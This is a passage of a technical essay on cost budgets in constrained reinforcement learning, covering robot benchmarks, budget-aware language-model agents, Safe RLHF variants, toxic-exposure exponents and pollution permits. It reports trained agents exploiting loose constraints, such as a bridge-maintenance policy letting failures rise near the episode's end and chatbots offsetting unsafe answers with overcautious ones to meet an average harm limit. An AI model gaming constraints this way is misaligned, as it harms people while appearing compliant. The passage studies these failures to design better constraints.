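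Whether the agent gains by waiting depends on how the cost discount factor, $\gamma_c$, compares with the reward discount factor, $\gamma_r$. If the two are equal, they cancel, and the agent compares only the undiscounted rewards. If the designer discounts cost more heavily than reward, the agent gains by waiting, and if the designer discounts reward more heavily, the agent gains by spending early. Achiam and colleagues use the same factor for both, as does *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018), while *Sauté RL* allows them to differ.

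Diminishing returns do not remove this effect. Suppose spending $x$ at any step earns an undiscounted reward of $\sqrt x$, and $\gamma_c=0.99$. The best policy then spends about 7.5 times as much at step 100 as at the start. If reward were discounted at the same rate, the best policy would spend the same amount at both steps.

When the discount factors are equal, the policy can also ignore the step number. A policy that depends only on the state can match another policy's discounted visit frequencies for one discount factor, but generally not for two at once. With different factors, the best policy may have to become less cautious over time, so it may need to depend on the step number, though not on past spending.

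When rewards and costs are discounted equally, discounting gives the agent no reason to wait, but its unspent budget still grows. In the ten-step example with $\gamma_r=\gamma_c=0.99$, an agent that waits until the last step could spend almost 11 units there instead of 10, if nothing capped its cost in that step. The agent still waits only because the last step offers a higher reward. If harm depends on actual rather than discounted cost, the larger burst of spending does more harm.

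Yu and colleagues point out that in endless tasks, a limit on discounted cost need not limit the long-run average cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could incur no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step forever. Its total discounted cost would be about 0.66, but its long-run average cost would be 1 per step, the same as if it had incurred that cost from the first step.

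## What trained systems do

An agent that is allowed to concentrate its cost may not do so, or it may exceed its limit. Benchmark results usually include only the mean cost per episode, which doesn't show how a trained agent distributes its cost. Tetteh and Fleming instead recorded the cost of every test episode. Other experiments, mostly with budgets of money, queries or tokens, provide some evidence about when agents spend within an episode.

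### Costs in the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms designed to limit expected total cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each add an adjustable multiplier to a standard learning method, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update. A simulated robot had to reach goals (PointGoal1 and its harder version, PointGoal2) or press buttons (PointButton1) among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes with varying layouts.

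| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Mean reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
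| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The last column, calculated from the previous two, shows how concentrated the cost is across episodes. It would be 10% if every episode had the same cost.

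Eight of the nine rows in the table have a mean above the budget. The ninth, CPO, has a mean within the budget but a tail far above it. That row averages three training runs, so it doesn't show whether each run met the budget. The robot trained with CPO also hardly did its task, earning a reward of 2.9 when other algorithms earned about 25.

A later experiment, in which the robot pushed a box, produced two similar cases. SAC-Lagrangian's cost averaged 8 overall and 76 in the worst tenth of episodes. For a method called OQ-SAC, the averages were 20 and 204. Neither method earned any meaningful reward. The worst tenth can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so practically all of OQ-SAC's cost fell in those episodes.

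In the table, too, policies with little reward tend to have the most concentrated costs. A robot that rarely moves but sometimes gets stuck in a hazard would produce this pattern, although the totals alone can't confirm that explanation. If it is right, the costs are uneven because the agent is incompetent, not because it exploits the freedom an average limit allows.

### Stricter constraints on navigation and running

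Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks. The first predicted whether the robot could still avoid violations from its current state, and ignored reward where it could not. The second added the remaining budget to the state, as in *Sauté RL*. The third adjusted the multiplier according to the tail of recent episode costs. The fourth estimated the tail of future costs separately for each state and action.

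All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1, where Tetteh and Fleming tried only the last two kinds, that average stayed between 200 and 420. They did 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single random seed. They had test results measured in the same way for 17 policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, and none met the tail limit.

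A policy of doing nothing would still meet every limit, provided that a robot can sit outside a hazard at no cost. The algorithms lost the reward without finding even that policy. The third method also had little data to learn from, because it used only the last ten training episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode.

The results were very different for running robots, whose only cost is for speeding. OQ-SAC, which penalises the estimated tail of future cost and explores actions that look promising but uncertain, kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run for three of four robots. For the fourth robot, it did so in four of five runs and narrowly exceeded the budget in the other, at 28.3.

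On the HalfCheetah task, OQ-SAC earned a reward of 2,868 with no cost. PPO-Lagrangian earned 10% more, but its mean cost was 548, and the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 581. Because these two costs are so close, nearly every episode must have been far over budget. The algorithm had failed to enforce its limit, and little of the cost was concentrated in the worst episodes, where a tail constraint could have reduced it.

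Algorithms could succeed here without a tail constraint. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail estimate with an ordinary mean, the worst episodes still stayed within budget in all six runs on the two tasks they tried. Ordinary expected-cost algorithms could also succeed when given a target below the real budget. With a target of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit on HalfCheetah and earned 1,693. With a target of 5, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian met it on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Each of these lower-target results came from a single run, and PPO-Lagrangian failed on HalfCheetah at every target.

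Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an algorithm can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and rewarding occur often. In 200 tests on HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode was within budget, and the typical reward was high. On PointButton1, some episodes combined a low cost with a high reward, but only 7% of episodes were within budget.

They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

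| Hazards | Mean reward | Episodes within budget | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The row for two hazards breaks the trend. Nearly every episode was within budget, but the six that weren't must have averaged between 177 and 194 to produce that tail. With only one run per row, this could be due to chance in training. The tail was unsafe at every number of hazards tested, so the experiment doesn't identify a number at which control becomes possible.

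Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge a basic confound in the comparison between navigation and running. Every success was on a running task and every failure on a navigation task, and the two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often safe, rewarding episodes occur. Tetteh and Fleming also set OQ-SAC's penalty weight separately for each task. Most results come from three training runs, and each run's tail estimate uses ten episodes.

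### When the cost arrives within an episode

An episode's high total cost doesn't show whether the violations came in a short burst or a long series. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cumulative cost for one OQ-SAC policy per task over 40 episodes. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations accumulated over much of the episode. For the running robots, cumulative cost stayed close to zero.

The way these tasks measure cost almost guarantees the first result. Each kind of violation adds 0 or 1 per step, so an episode with a cost of 400 must contain hundreds of steps with a violation, or somewhat fewer if several kinds occur together. A burst of a few steps could use up the budget of 25 but could not produce a total that large, so a plot of episodes with costs in the hundreds is unlikely to reveal one.

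The curves also can't show whether a robot was saving its budget for later. A robot with no violations for 500 steps and many afterwards might have been saving, or it might have reached the hazards late. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to change the remaining budget or the later opportunities and see whether the robot's early behaviour changed. An expected budget gives an agent no reason to save, so tests with hard or refilling budgets are more informative.

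### Agents with money, queries or tokens to spend

In three recent studies of how agents use such budgets, the budget limits a resource rather than harm. Only one of them, a study of bridges, also measures physical harm, as the probability that a bridge fails.

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent to maintain three simulated bridges for 20 years. It received 10 units of money every four years and lost whatever it hadn't spent. Each year it could leave a bridge alone or pay 1, 2 or 4 units for minor repairs, major repairs or replacement. For every year in which all three bridges survived, it earned a reward of $1-c/12$, where $c$ was that year's spending.

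An agent that loses its unspent money may have a reason to spend it just before the reload. Gross tested for this by always telling the trained policy that it was in the same year of the four-year cycle. A program then calculated the exact probability that the policy would ever run out of money. The probabilities for the first to fourth years were about 1, 15, 49 and 4 in ten million. Gross concludes from the low figure for the fourth year that the policy hadn't learned to exploit the coming reload.

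This may not be strong evidence about saving up. The policy almost never ran out of money, so the budget hardly constrained it. Every unit it spent also reduced its reward, so it had no reason to use up leftover money on bridges in good condition. As Gross describes the model, the budget reloads before the cost of the fourth year's work is deducted, so that work would use the new allowance and the third year would be the last chance to use the old one. The probability does peak in the third year, although it is tiny throughout.

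The same policy did exploit the end of the 20 years. When Gross made it act as if it were always in the last four years, the probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. A failure removes only the reward from the remaining years, while a replacement immediately removes a third of a year's reward. Near the end, neglect therefore earns more reward and shifts harm past year 20, when failures no longer count. The 7.5% is not the policy's normal failure rate, and the result comes from one training run with invented deterioration rates.

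A budget that actually runs out gives clearer evidence about timing. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that must remember an instruction until some condition holds, such as an instruction to release an order once it has passed inspection. The agent has a fixed number of checks for a simulated week to find out whether the condition holds.

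The two policies differed only in the schedules they learned to imitate. The short-sighted policy copied schedules that always chose the most useful checks at the current step. The far-sighted policy copied schedules calculated with full knowledge of the week, though it had only past and present information when it ran. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken actions.

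| Policy | Checks allowed | First quarter | Second | Third | Last | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 10 | 5.67 | 3.70 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.637 |
| Far-sighted | 10 | 3.70 | 5.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.655 |
| Short-sighted | 21 | 6.17 | 6.80 | 5.97 | 1.97 | 0.716 |
| Far-sighted | 21 | 5.43 | 6.43 | 5.67 | 3.13 | 0.724 |

The far-sighted policy used fewer checks at the start and more later, which counts as saving up here. With a budget of 21 checks, this spread them more evenly. With a budget of 10, the policy moved checks from the first quarter to the second and third but left none for the last. A separate rule allowed at most two checks per step, so neither policy could have produced a large burst.

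With 31 or 42 checks, there was no longer a reason to save them. The two kinds of schedule agreed throughout the training data, so the resulting policies were identical. Di and colleagues also kept the limit at 21 and added 21 events worth checking for. The best schedule in hindsight then beat the short-sighted schedule at the same cost, though it had no advantage before. This fits the theory of hard budgets, in which an agent saves when later uses compete with present ones. But these policies learned to save by imitating precalculated schedules, so the study doesn't show that an agent would learn to save through reinforcement learning.

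In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks on simulated apps by writing code over several turns. The budget limited the number of turns, the amount of text generated or the number of calls to the apps' functions, and the agent saw its remaining budget at every turn.

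When told its budget but not yet trained to keep to it, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within 36 turns. Training with rewards that penalised exceeding the budget generally improved on this result, and on training for task success alone. Agents learned to use more resources on harder tasks, and to use more turns and text when they had a larger budget for them.

A limit on turns also led agents to do more in each turn. With a budget of 10 turns, several of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 function calls per turn, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 turns. An agent trained only for task success made about one. All the agents had received advice to combine calls, but only those trained with a budget followed it more closely when turns were scarce. This is what the designer wants if the goal is to save turns. But if each call could do damage, the budget would encourage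 the agent to take more risk in each turn.

One of the simplest rewards gave zero to any episode that went over budget, even if the agent completed the task. In the ten-step example, an agent under a chance constraint had reason to keep spending once it was over the limit, but under this reward, overruns stayed fairly small, probably because an agent over budget could no longer earn any reward.

Lamb and colleagues also warn against pooling a constraint over different budgets. Suppose half of the tasks have tight budgets and half have generous ones, and the agent may overspend on 10% of tasks overall. It could then overspend on 20% of the tight ones and none of the others. Two of their methods therefore set a separate limit on the rate of overspending for each budget. Most of their comparisons use one training run per method. Their main measures cover the total spent in an episode, so they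 give little indication of when the agents spent it.

### Average limits on harmful answers

Chatbot designers met similar offsetting when they began to treat harmful answers as a cost. Developers usually train language models on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. If one reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two can conflict, and the balance between them is hard to control.

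Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separated them. It trains one model to score helpfulness, $R(x,y)$, and another to score harm, $C(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A positive harm score marks the answer as unsafe. The language model then learns to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le 0 .$$

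The KL term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The rest is a linear constraint with an adjustable multiplier, as in robot tasks. Each episode is one answer, and the whole cost arrives with its last token (a word or part of a word), so the constraint can't produce or prevent a burst of cost within an answer. Only the variation in cost between answers matters.

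In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a weakness they call "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although half of its answers are unsafe.

In the robot tasks, costs are never negative, so a harmless episode can at most leave its share of the budget unused. Here, harmless answers have negative costs, and the more negative the cost, the more room it creates for harmful answers. One answer with a cost of −50 offsets ten with a cost of 5. A model can therefore meet the limit by becoming needlessly cautious on some prompts while remaining unsafe on others.

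The scale of the scores makes this worse. The harm model's training assumes that people label an answer with cost $C$ unsafe with probability $1/(1+e^{-C})$. By this formula, a cost of 5 means a probability of 99.3% and a cost of −10 means practically zero, so the expected share of unsafe answers in the example is about 50%. A single answer with the average cost of −2.5 would have a probability of only 7.6%. The harm model also learns from comparisons between answers, so its scores don't correspond exactly to probabilities, but there is still no good reason to expect their average to measure average harm.

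Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Once a model meets that limit, the multiplier falls and training rewards little besides helpfulness.

Their method, rectified policy optimization or RePO, clips each answer's cost at zero before averaging:

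$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,[C(x,y)]_+\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

Safe answers can therefore no longer offset unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ grows as long as the model produces unsafe answers and never falls, though the algorithm used in practice caps it. Each update uses safe answers only to make the model more helpful, and unsafe ones to balance helpfulness against harm. Training therefore does not reward making an already safe answer more cautious. When started from the same model, this training reduced the number of unsafe answers.

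They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models that started out with an average cost above the limit:

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe according to harm model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
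| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF ended far below its limit of zero on average harm in both cases, but the same harm model that guided training still classified 9% and 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO more than halved both figures and was also more helpful. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, also rated RePO as an improvement. It classified many more answers as unsafe than the harm model did, but it mostly judged answers to different prompts, so the two safety columns aren't directly comparable.

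RePO also reached a lower mean cost, so the improvement is harder to attribute to clipping alone. On Llama, the mean was 5.5 points lower than with Safe RLHF, and a stricter average limit might have produced some of the same improvement. The Alpaca result is more persuasive because unsafe answers fell from 9.4% to 3.9% while the mean differed by only 1.35.

### Confidence limits and stochastic dominance

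Later replacements for the limit on average cost control different things. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, as replacing the ordinary limit on expected cost with a high-confidence one. A designer can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of answers, and the true average may be higher than the estimate. A high-confidence limit protects against that error, but it still applies to the average, so harmless answers could offset harmful ones even if the guarantee were certain.

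Their own method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of answers do not exceed, so that $Q(0.9)$ marks the start of the worst tenth. If the new model's $Q$ is no higher than the starting model's at every $q$, its costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Every percentile is then at least as good as before. Since few pairs of models satisfy this exactly, the method requires a certain total improvement:

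$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big]_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa .$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which percentiles matter. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while weights on only the worst tenth correspond to CVaR.

The clipping in this formula works in the opposite direction from RePO's, adding up the improvements and ignoring the percentiles that got worse. Suppose every answer from the starting model costs 0, while the new model's answers cost −20 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the total improvement is 18, which satisfies the $\kappa=10$ used in the experiments, even though the cost of the worst tenth has risen from 0 to 100.

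Putting all the weight on the worst tenth rules out this example but not a smaller version of it. If the worst 5% of answers rise to 100 and the next 5% fall to −30, the weighted improvement is 15, and the constraint holds even though the average of the worst tenth rises from 0 to 35. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the corresponding risk measure improves by at least $\kappa$ if no weighted percentile gets worse. They report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

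| Method | What it limits | What can still be offset |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | average cost | harmful answers, by very harmless ones |
| HC-RLHF | average cost, with high confidence | harmful answers, by very harmless ones |
| RePO | average of the clipped costs | harm, by helpfulness, because the penalty weight has a cap |
| Dominance, equal weights | total improvement over all percentiles | worse percentiles, by better ones |
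| Dominance, CVaR weights | total improvement within the worst fraction | worse percentiles, by better ones within that fraction |

Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times with each method. They gave Safe RLHF an average limit of −10, to match the improvement that their own method required. The harm model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after dominance training with CVaR weights. The improvement over Safe RLHF depended on the weights, although they describe it as consistent. Equal weights gave 92%, and weights concentrated around a single percentile gave 88%, with large differences between runs. Four other sets of weights, all emphasising the worse answers, gave 94% to 96%.

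The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, yet its worst answers were less harmful and fewer of its answers were unsafe. A stricter average limit can't explain both results, so this is better evidence for limiting the tail than the comparison with RePO. But the CVaR version gave the more helpful answer less often. Three of the other versions reached or nearly reached 96% while being about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

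The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of prompts unseen in training and designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A version that gave steadily more weight to worse answers did better, judged less harmful than Safe RLHF on 30.4% of prompts and more harmful on 20.7%.

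## When a burst does more harm than the same cost spread out

The dispute over the linear budget is about whether concentrated cost does more harm than the same cost spread out. The answer depends on what the cost does to people, machines or the environment, so experiments with trained agents can't settle it.

### One exponent

Suppose that a step with cost $c$ does harm $c^p$, and that the harm from different steps adds up. An agent with a total cost of $C$ can incur it all in one step or divide it equally among $k$ steps. The burst multiplies the harm by

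$$\frac{C^p}{k\,(C/k)^p}=k^{p-1}.$$

The total $C$ cancels, so only the number of steps and the exponent matter.

| Exponent $p$ | One step instead of 10 | One step instead of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 3,600 |

The last column compares the sprint van with the steady van. If harm is proportional to excess speed, the two are equally bad. If harm grows with the square of excess speed, the sprint is 60 times as bad. Jensen's inequality implies that the sprint is worse whenever harm is a strictly convex function of excess speed. With $p=0.5$, harm grows with the square root of excess speed, and the sprint does about an eighth as much harm as the steady van. Noise at night might work this way, since the first loud minute wakes people and a louder one adds little harm.

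### The break-even price

A burst that does more harm may still be worthwhile if it earns enough. To compare the two, let $\mu$ be the amount of reward that would offset one unit of harm, and let harm be the sum of squared costs. In the ten-step example, where a unit of cost earns 1.1 in the last step and 1 in the others, the net values are

$$\text{full burst: } 11-100\mu,\qquad \text{even spending: } 10.1-10\mu .$$

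The burst gains 0.9 in reward and adds $90\mu$ in harm, so it beats even spending only if $\mu$ is below 0.01.

Other plans may be better than both. If the agent uses its whole budget and $\mu$ is at least 0.005, the best plan puts $1+0.045/\mu$ in the tenth step and $1-0.005/\mu$ in each of the others.

| Price of harm $\mu$ | Best cost in the tenth step | Net value of best plan | Net value of even spending | Net value of full burst |
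|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11.00 | 10.10 | 11.00 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 10.50 | 10.05 | 10.50 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 10.23 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 9.12 | 9.10 | 1.00 |

Between 0.005 and 0.01, the full burst still beats even spending, but a partial burst beats both.

Convex harm doesn't by itself rule out bursts. If a unit of cost in the tenth step earned 5 instead of 1.1, then at $\mu=0.1$ the full burst would be worth $50-10=40$, while spending evenly would be worth $14-1=13$. A van carrying blood to an operating theatre might face rewards like these.

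An agent under a linear budget takes the full burst whatever $\mu$ is. If the designer assumes that $\mu$ is 0 when it is really 0.1, the net value in the original example is 1.0 instead of 9.1. The opposite mistake, enforcing even spending when bursts are harmless, loses only 0.9 in that example, but it would lose 36 if the reward in the last step were 5. A designer who is unsure about the harm should therefore find out how much the agent could gain from a burst.

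### Measured exponents for poisonous gases

Toxicologists have estimated this exponent for many gases. They started from Haber's rule, under which the effect of a gas depends on its concentration $C$ multiplied by the exposure time $t$. Under this rule, which corresponds to $p=1$, breathing twice the concentration for half the time has the same effect.

Ten Berge, Zwart and Appelman (1986), in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases*, reanalysed animal experiments that had varied both quantities. They found that $C\times t$ did not always predict deaths well, whereas the toxic load

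$$C^n\times t$$

often did, with an exponent $n$ that differed from 1. According to the National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001), their values of $n$ for about 20 chemicals ranged from 0.8 to 3.5.

The exponent $n$ plays the same role as $p$, because each minute at concentration $C$ adds $C^n$ to the load. *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro* describes a derivation by Breck that starts from this assumption. Breck gave no biological reason for the power, so the formula is mainly a curve that fits data.

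California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) collected estimates of $n$ from many studies in *Value of the Haber's Law Exponent (n) for various gases and vapors* (2008). The table shows six of them, all based on deaths. The last column gives the factor by which the toxic load changes if the same $C\times t$ arrives in 15 minutes instead of an hour.

| Gas or vapour | Exponent $n$ | Change in toxic load |
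|---|---|---|
| Allyl chloride | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Trichloroethylene | 0.8 | × 0.76 |
| Phosgene | 1 | × 1 |
| Ammonia | 2.02 | × 4.1 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 2.7 | × 10.6 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 3.5 | × 32 |

These factors apply to the load, not to the number of deaths, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the load grows.

When the exponent is below 1, spreading the same total exposure over a longer time does more harm. The National Research Council gives the example of dimethylhydrazine, which had a fitted exponent of 0.8. The concentration that killed half of the dogs was 22,300 parts per million (ppm) over 5 minutes and 981 ppm over an hour. Multiplying by time gives totals of about 111,500 and 58,900 ppm-minutes, so roughly half the total exposure was as lethal when it lasted an hour.

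A single gas can have several exponents. For chlorine in rats, OEHHA lists 2.8 for exposures of 30 to 60 minutes, but 1.0 for exposures of one to four hours. For ammonia, it lists 4.6 for irritation in people, more than twice the value for deaths in rats. A designer who uses one exponent for all violations of a given kind could similarly misjudge the harm, since the right value may depend on how long the violation lasts and which injury matters.

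### What happens when exposure comes in pulses

Most of these estimates come from steady exposures, so using them to predict the effect of bursts is an extrapolation. *Acute toxicity when concentration varies with time* (2016) tested this extrapolation on rats breathing carbon monoxide. The toxic load formula fitted well for continuous exposures of 10 to 60 minutes, with $n=1.74$. Other rats breathed the gas in pulses of 10 or 20 minutes, separated by a recovery period. Their death rates were closer to those from a single pulse than to those from an hour-long exposure with the same average concentration or toxic load. When one pulse was three times as concentrated as the other, only the stronger one contributed to deaths.

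The formula ignores gaps between exposures, so it misses the benefit of recovery. *A model for the toxic dose under time-varying concentration* (Kaplan, 2009) builds recovery into the dose itself. This often lowers the predicted number of casualties, especially when exposure is intermittent.

Hydrogen cyanide has been harder to model. Slawik, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Are Toxic Load-Based Toxicity Models Consistent with Experimental Observations*, analysed 34 trials of steady exposure, each with ten rats. Their estimate of $n$ ranged from 1.12 to 1.79, depending on which exposure durations they included, and no single set of parameters fitted all the durations from 2.3 to 30 minutes. They could not tell whether experimental error or the rats' physiology caused the poor fit. *Independent analysis of time-varying hydrogen cyanide gas exposures on rats* (2019) found that none of the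 toxic load models it considered fitted the varying exposures well.

There is good evidence that intensity often affects harm even when the total is the same, but much weaker evidence that a sum of $c^p$ measures the harm of any sequence of bursts.

### Why workplaces use several limits at once

Workplace rules deal with this uncertainty by limiting exposure over several lengths of time. ACGIH, an American association of workplace health specialists, publishes guidelines for hundreds of substances. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* describes three kinds of limit on what workers breathe:

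| Limit | What it applies to | Closest constraint on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted average | the average over an eight-hour day | a budget for the episode |
| Short-term exposure limit | the average over any 15 minutes | a limit on a sliding window |
| Ceiling | the concentration at any moment | a per-step limit |

The average is the most practical measure for most substances, and it suits effects that build up over a working life. The short-term limit guards against irritation, irreversible tissue damage, effects that depend on the rate of exposure, and narcosis, which is drowsiness that could cause an accident or prevent a worker from escaping. ACGIH recommends a ceiling for substances that act very quickly.

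A worker's exposure may also be between the average limit and the short-term limit at most four times a day, for less than 15 minutes each time, with at least an hour between exposures. An ordinary budget or cap has no equivalent of the hour's gap, though a window rule comes closer to one.

Many substances have an average exposure limit but no short-term one. For these, ACGIH advises that exposure should go above three times the average limit on no more than four occasions a day, an hour apart and for up to 15 minutes each, and that no 15-minute average should exceed five times the limit. Four 15-minute peaks at five times the limit use only five eighths of the day's allowance. ACGIH also warns against using a mathematical model to justify exposure at eight times the limit for one hour and none for the rest of the shift, a schedule that meets the eight-hour average exactly, just as the sprint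 van meets its budget.

The factor of three came from statistics on well-controlled industrial processes, not from measurements of harm. In those processes, only about 5% of short-term readings exceed roughly three times the typical level, so a higher peak suggested that something had gone wrong. ACGIH now adds a precautionary reason, that peaks may cause acute effects nobody has yet documented. A cap on an agent could serve both purposes, since an unusually large cost may indicate a fault even when it does little damage.

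American law uses a similar combination for some substances. *TABLE Z-2*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, sets an eight-hour average limit of 20 ppm for carbon disulfide and a ceiling of 30 ppm. Exposure may exceed the ceiling for up to 30 minutes, but may not exceed 100 ppm.

The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a substance with an eight-hour average limit of 10 ppm, a ceiling of 25 ppm and a peak limit of 50 ppm. A worker may be exposed to between 25 and 50 ppm for up to 10 minutes, but lower exposure during the rest of the shift must make up for it. Ten minutes at 50 ppm use 500 of the day's 4,800 ppm-minutes, leaving an average of about 9.1 ppm for the remaining time. If the eight-hour average were the only limit, the worker could breathe 480 ppm for those ten minutes, provided there was no exposure during the rest of the shift. Under the full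 rule, low exposure at other times can offset a peak in the total, but it doesn't allow a higher or longer peak.

### Pollution permits with the right total and the wrong timing

Economists have studied saving up in markets for pollution permits. A government issues a fixed number of permits, and a firm must surrender one for each unit it emits. Many schemes let firms bank unused permits for later, and some let them borrow from future allowances. Hasegawa and Salant (2015) review this research in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*. If firms can bank and borrow freely, they meet the limit on total emissions at the lowest discounted cost of reducing emissions.

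Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable Permits for the Control of Environmental-Pollution*, found that in many cases firms would emit too much early and too little later.

A firm that can earn 5% interest on its money prefers to postpone the expense of abatement. Firms therefore shift emissions from later years to earlier ones until the price of a permit rises by 5% a year. If abatement costs and damage depend only on current emissions, in the same way every year, and damage grows at least in proportion to emissions, the best plan is to emit the same amount every year. In the permit market, emissions instead decline over time, even if their total is correct. Kling and Rubin suggest that a scheme that lets firms shift emissions in this way could be worse than no regulation.

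The earlier formula for the price of cost over time, $(\gamma_c/\gamma_r)^t$, gives the same result. Permits keep their full value ($\gamma_c=1$) and firms discount money at 5% a year ($\gamma_r=1/1.05$), so the price grows by 5% a year.

Kling and Rubin's remedy, which they call modified banking, is to add interest to banked and borrowed permits. A firm that banks one permit gets back 1.05 a year later, and a firm that borrows one must repay 1.05. The money price of a permit then stays constant, so firms no longer gain by emitting early. The scheme still requires the right number of permits, and Kling and Rubin caution that its value depends on how far damages are linear and unchanging over time.

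According to Hasegawa and Salant, Leiby and Rubin (2001) extended the remedy to pollutants that accumulate, but conceded that the regulator must know how damage changes over time and what abatement costs. A regulator who knew both might prefer to issue the right number of permits for each period and forbid banking.

Yates and Cronshaw (2001) considered a regulator who does not know the firms' costs. Banking and borrowing permits lets firms emit more when abatement is most expensive, but also makes emissions less even. With quadratic costs and damages, and under certain further conditions, this flexibility is worthwhile only if the marginal damage curve is flatter than the marginal abatement cost curve. Feng and Zhao (2006) reached a similar conclusion when firms were also uncertain about their future costs. Innes (2003) showed that trading over time can achieve the best outcome if the regulator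 also sets suitable fines for violations.

Yates and Cronshaw's result suggests weighing the curvature of the harm an agent causes against the curvature of its reward. Letting the agent choose when to incur cost is most useful when its opportunities vary in ways the designer cannot predict, and most dangerous when harm rises steeply with intensity.

### Harm that stays or heals

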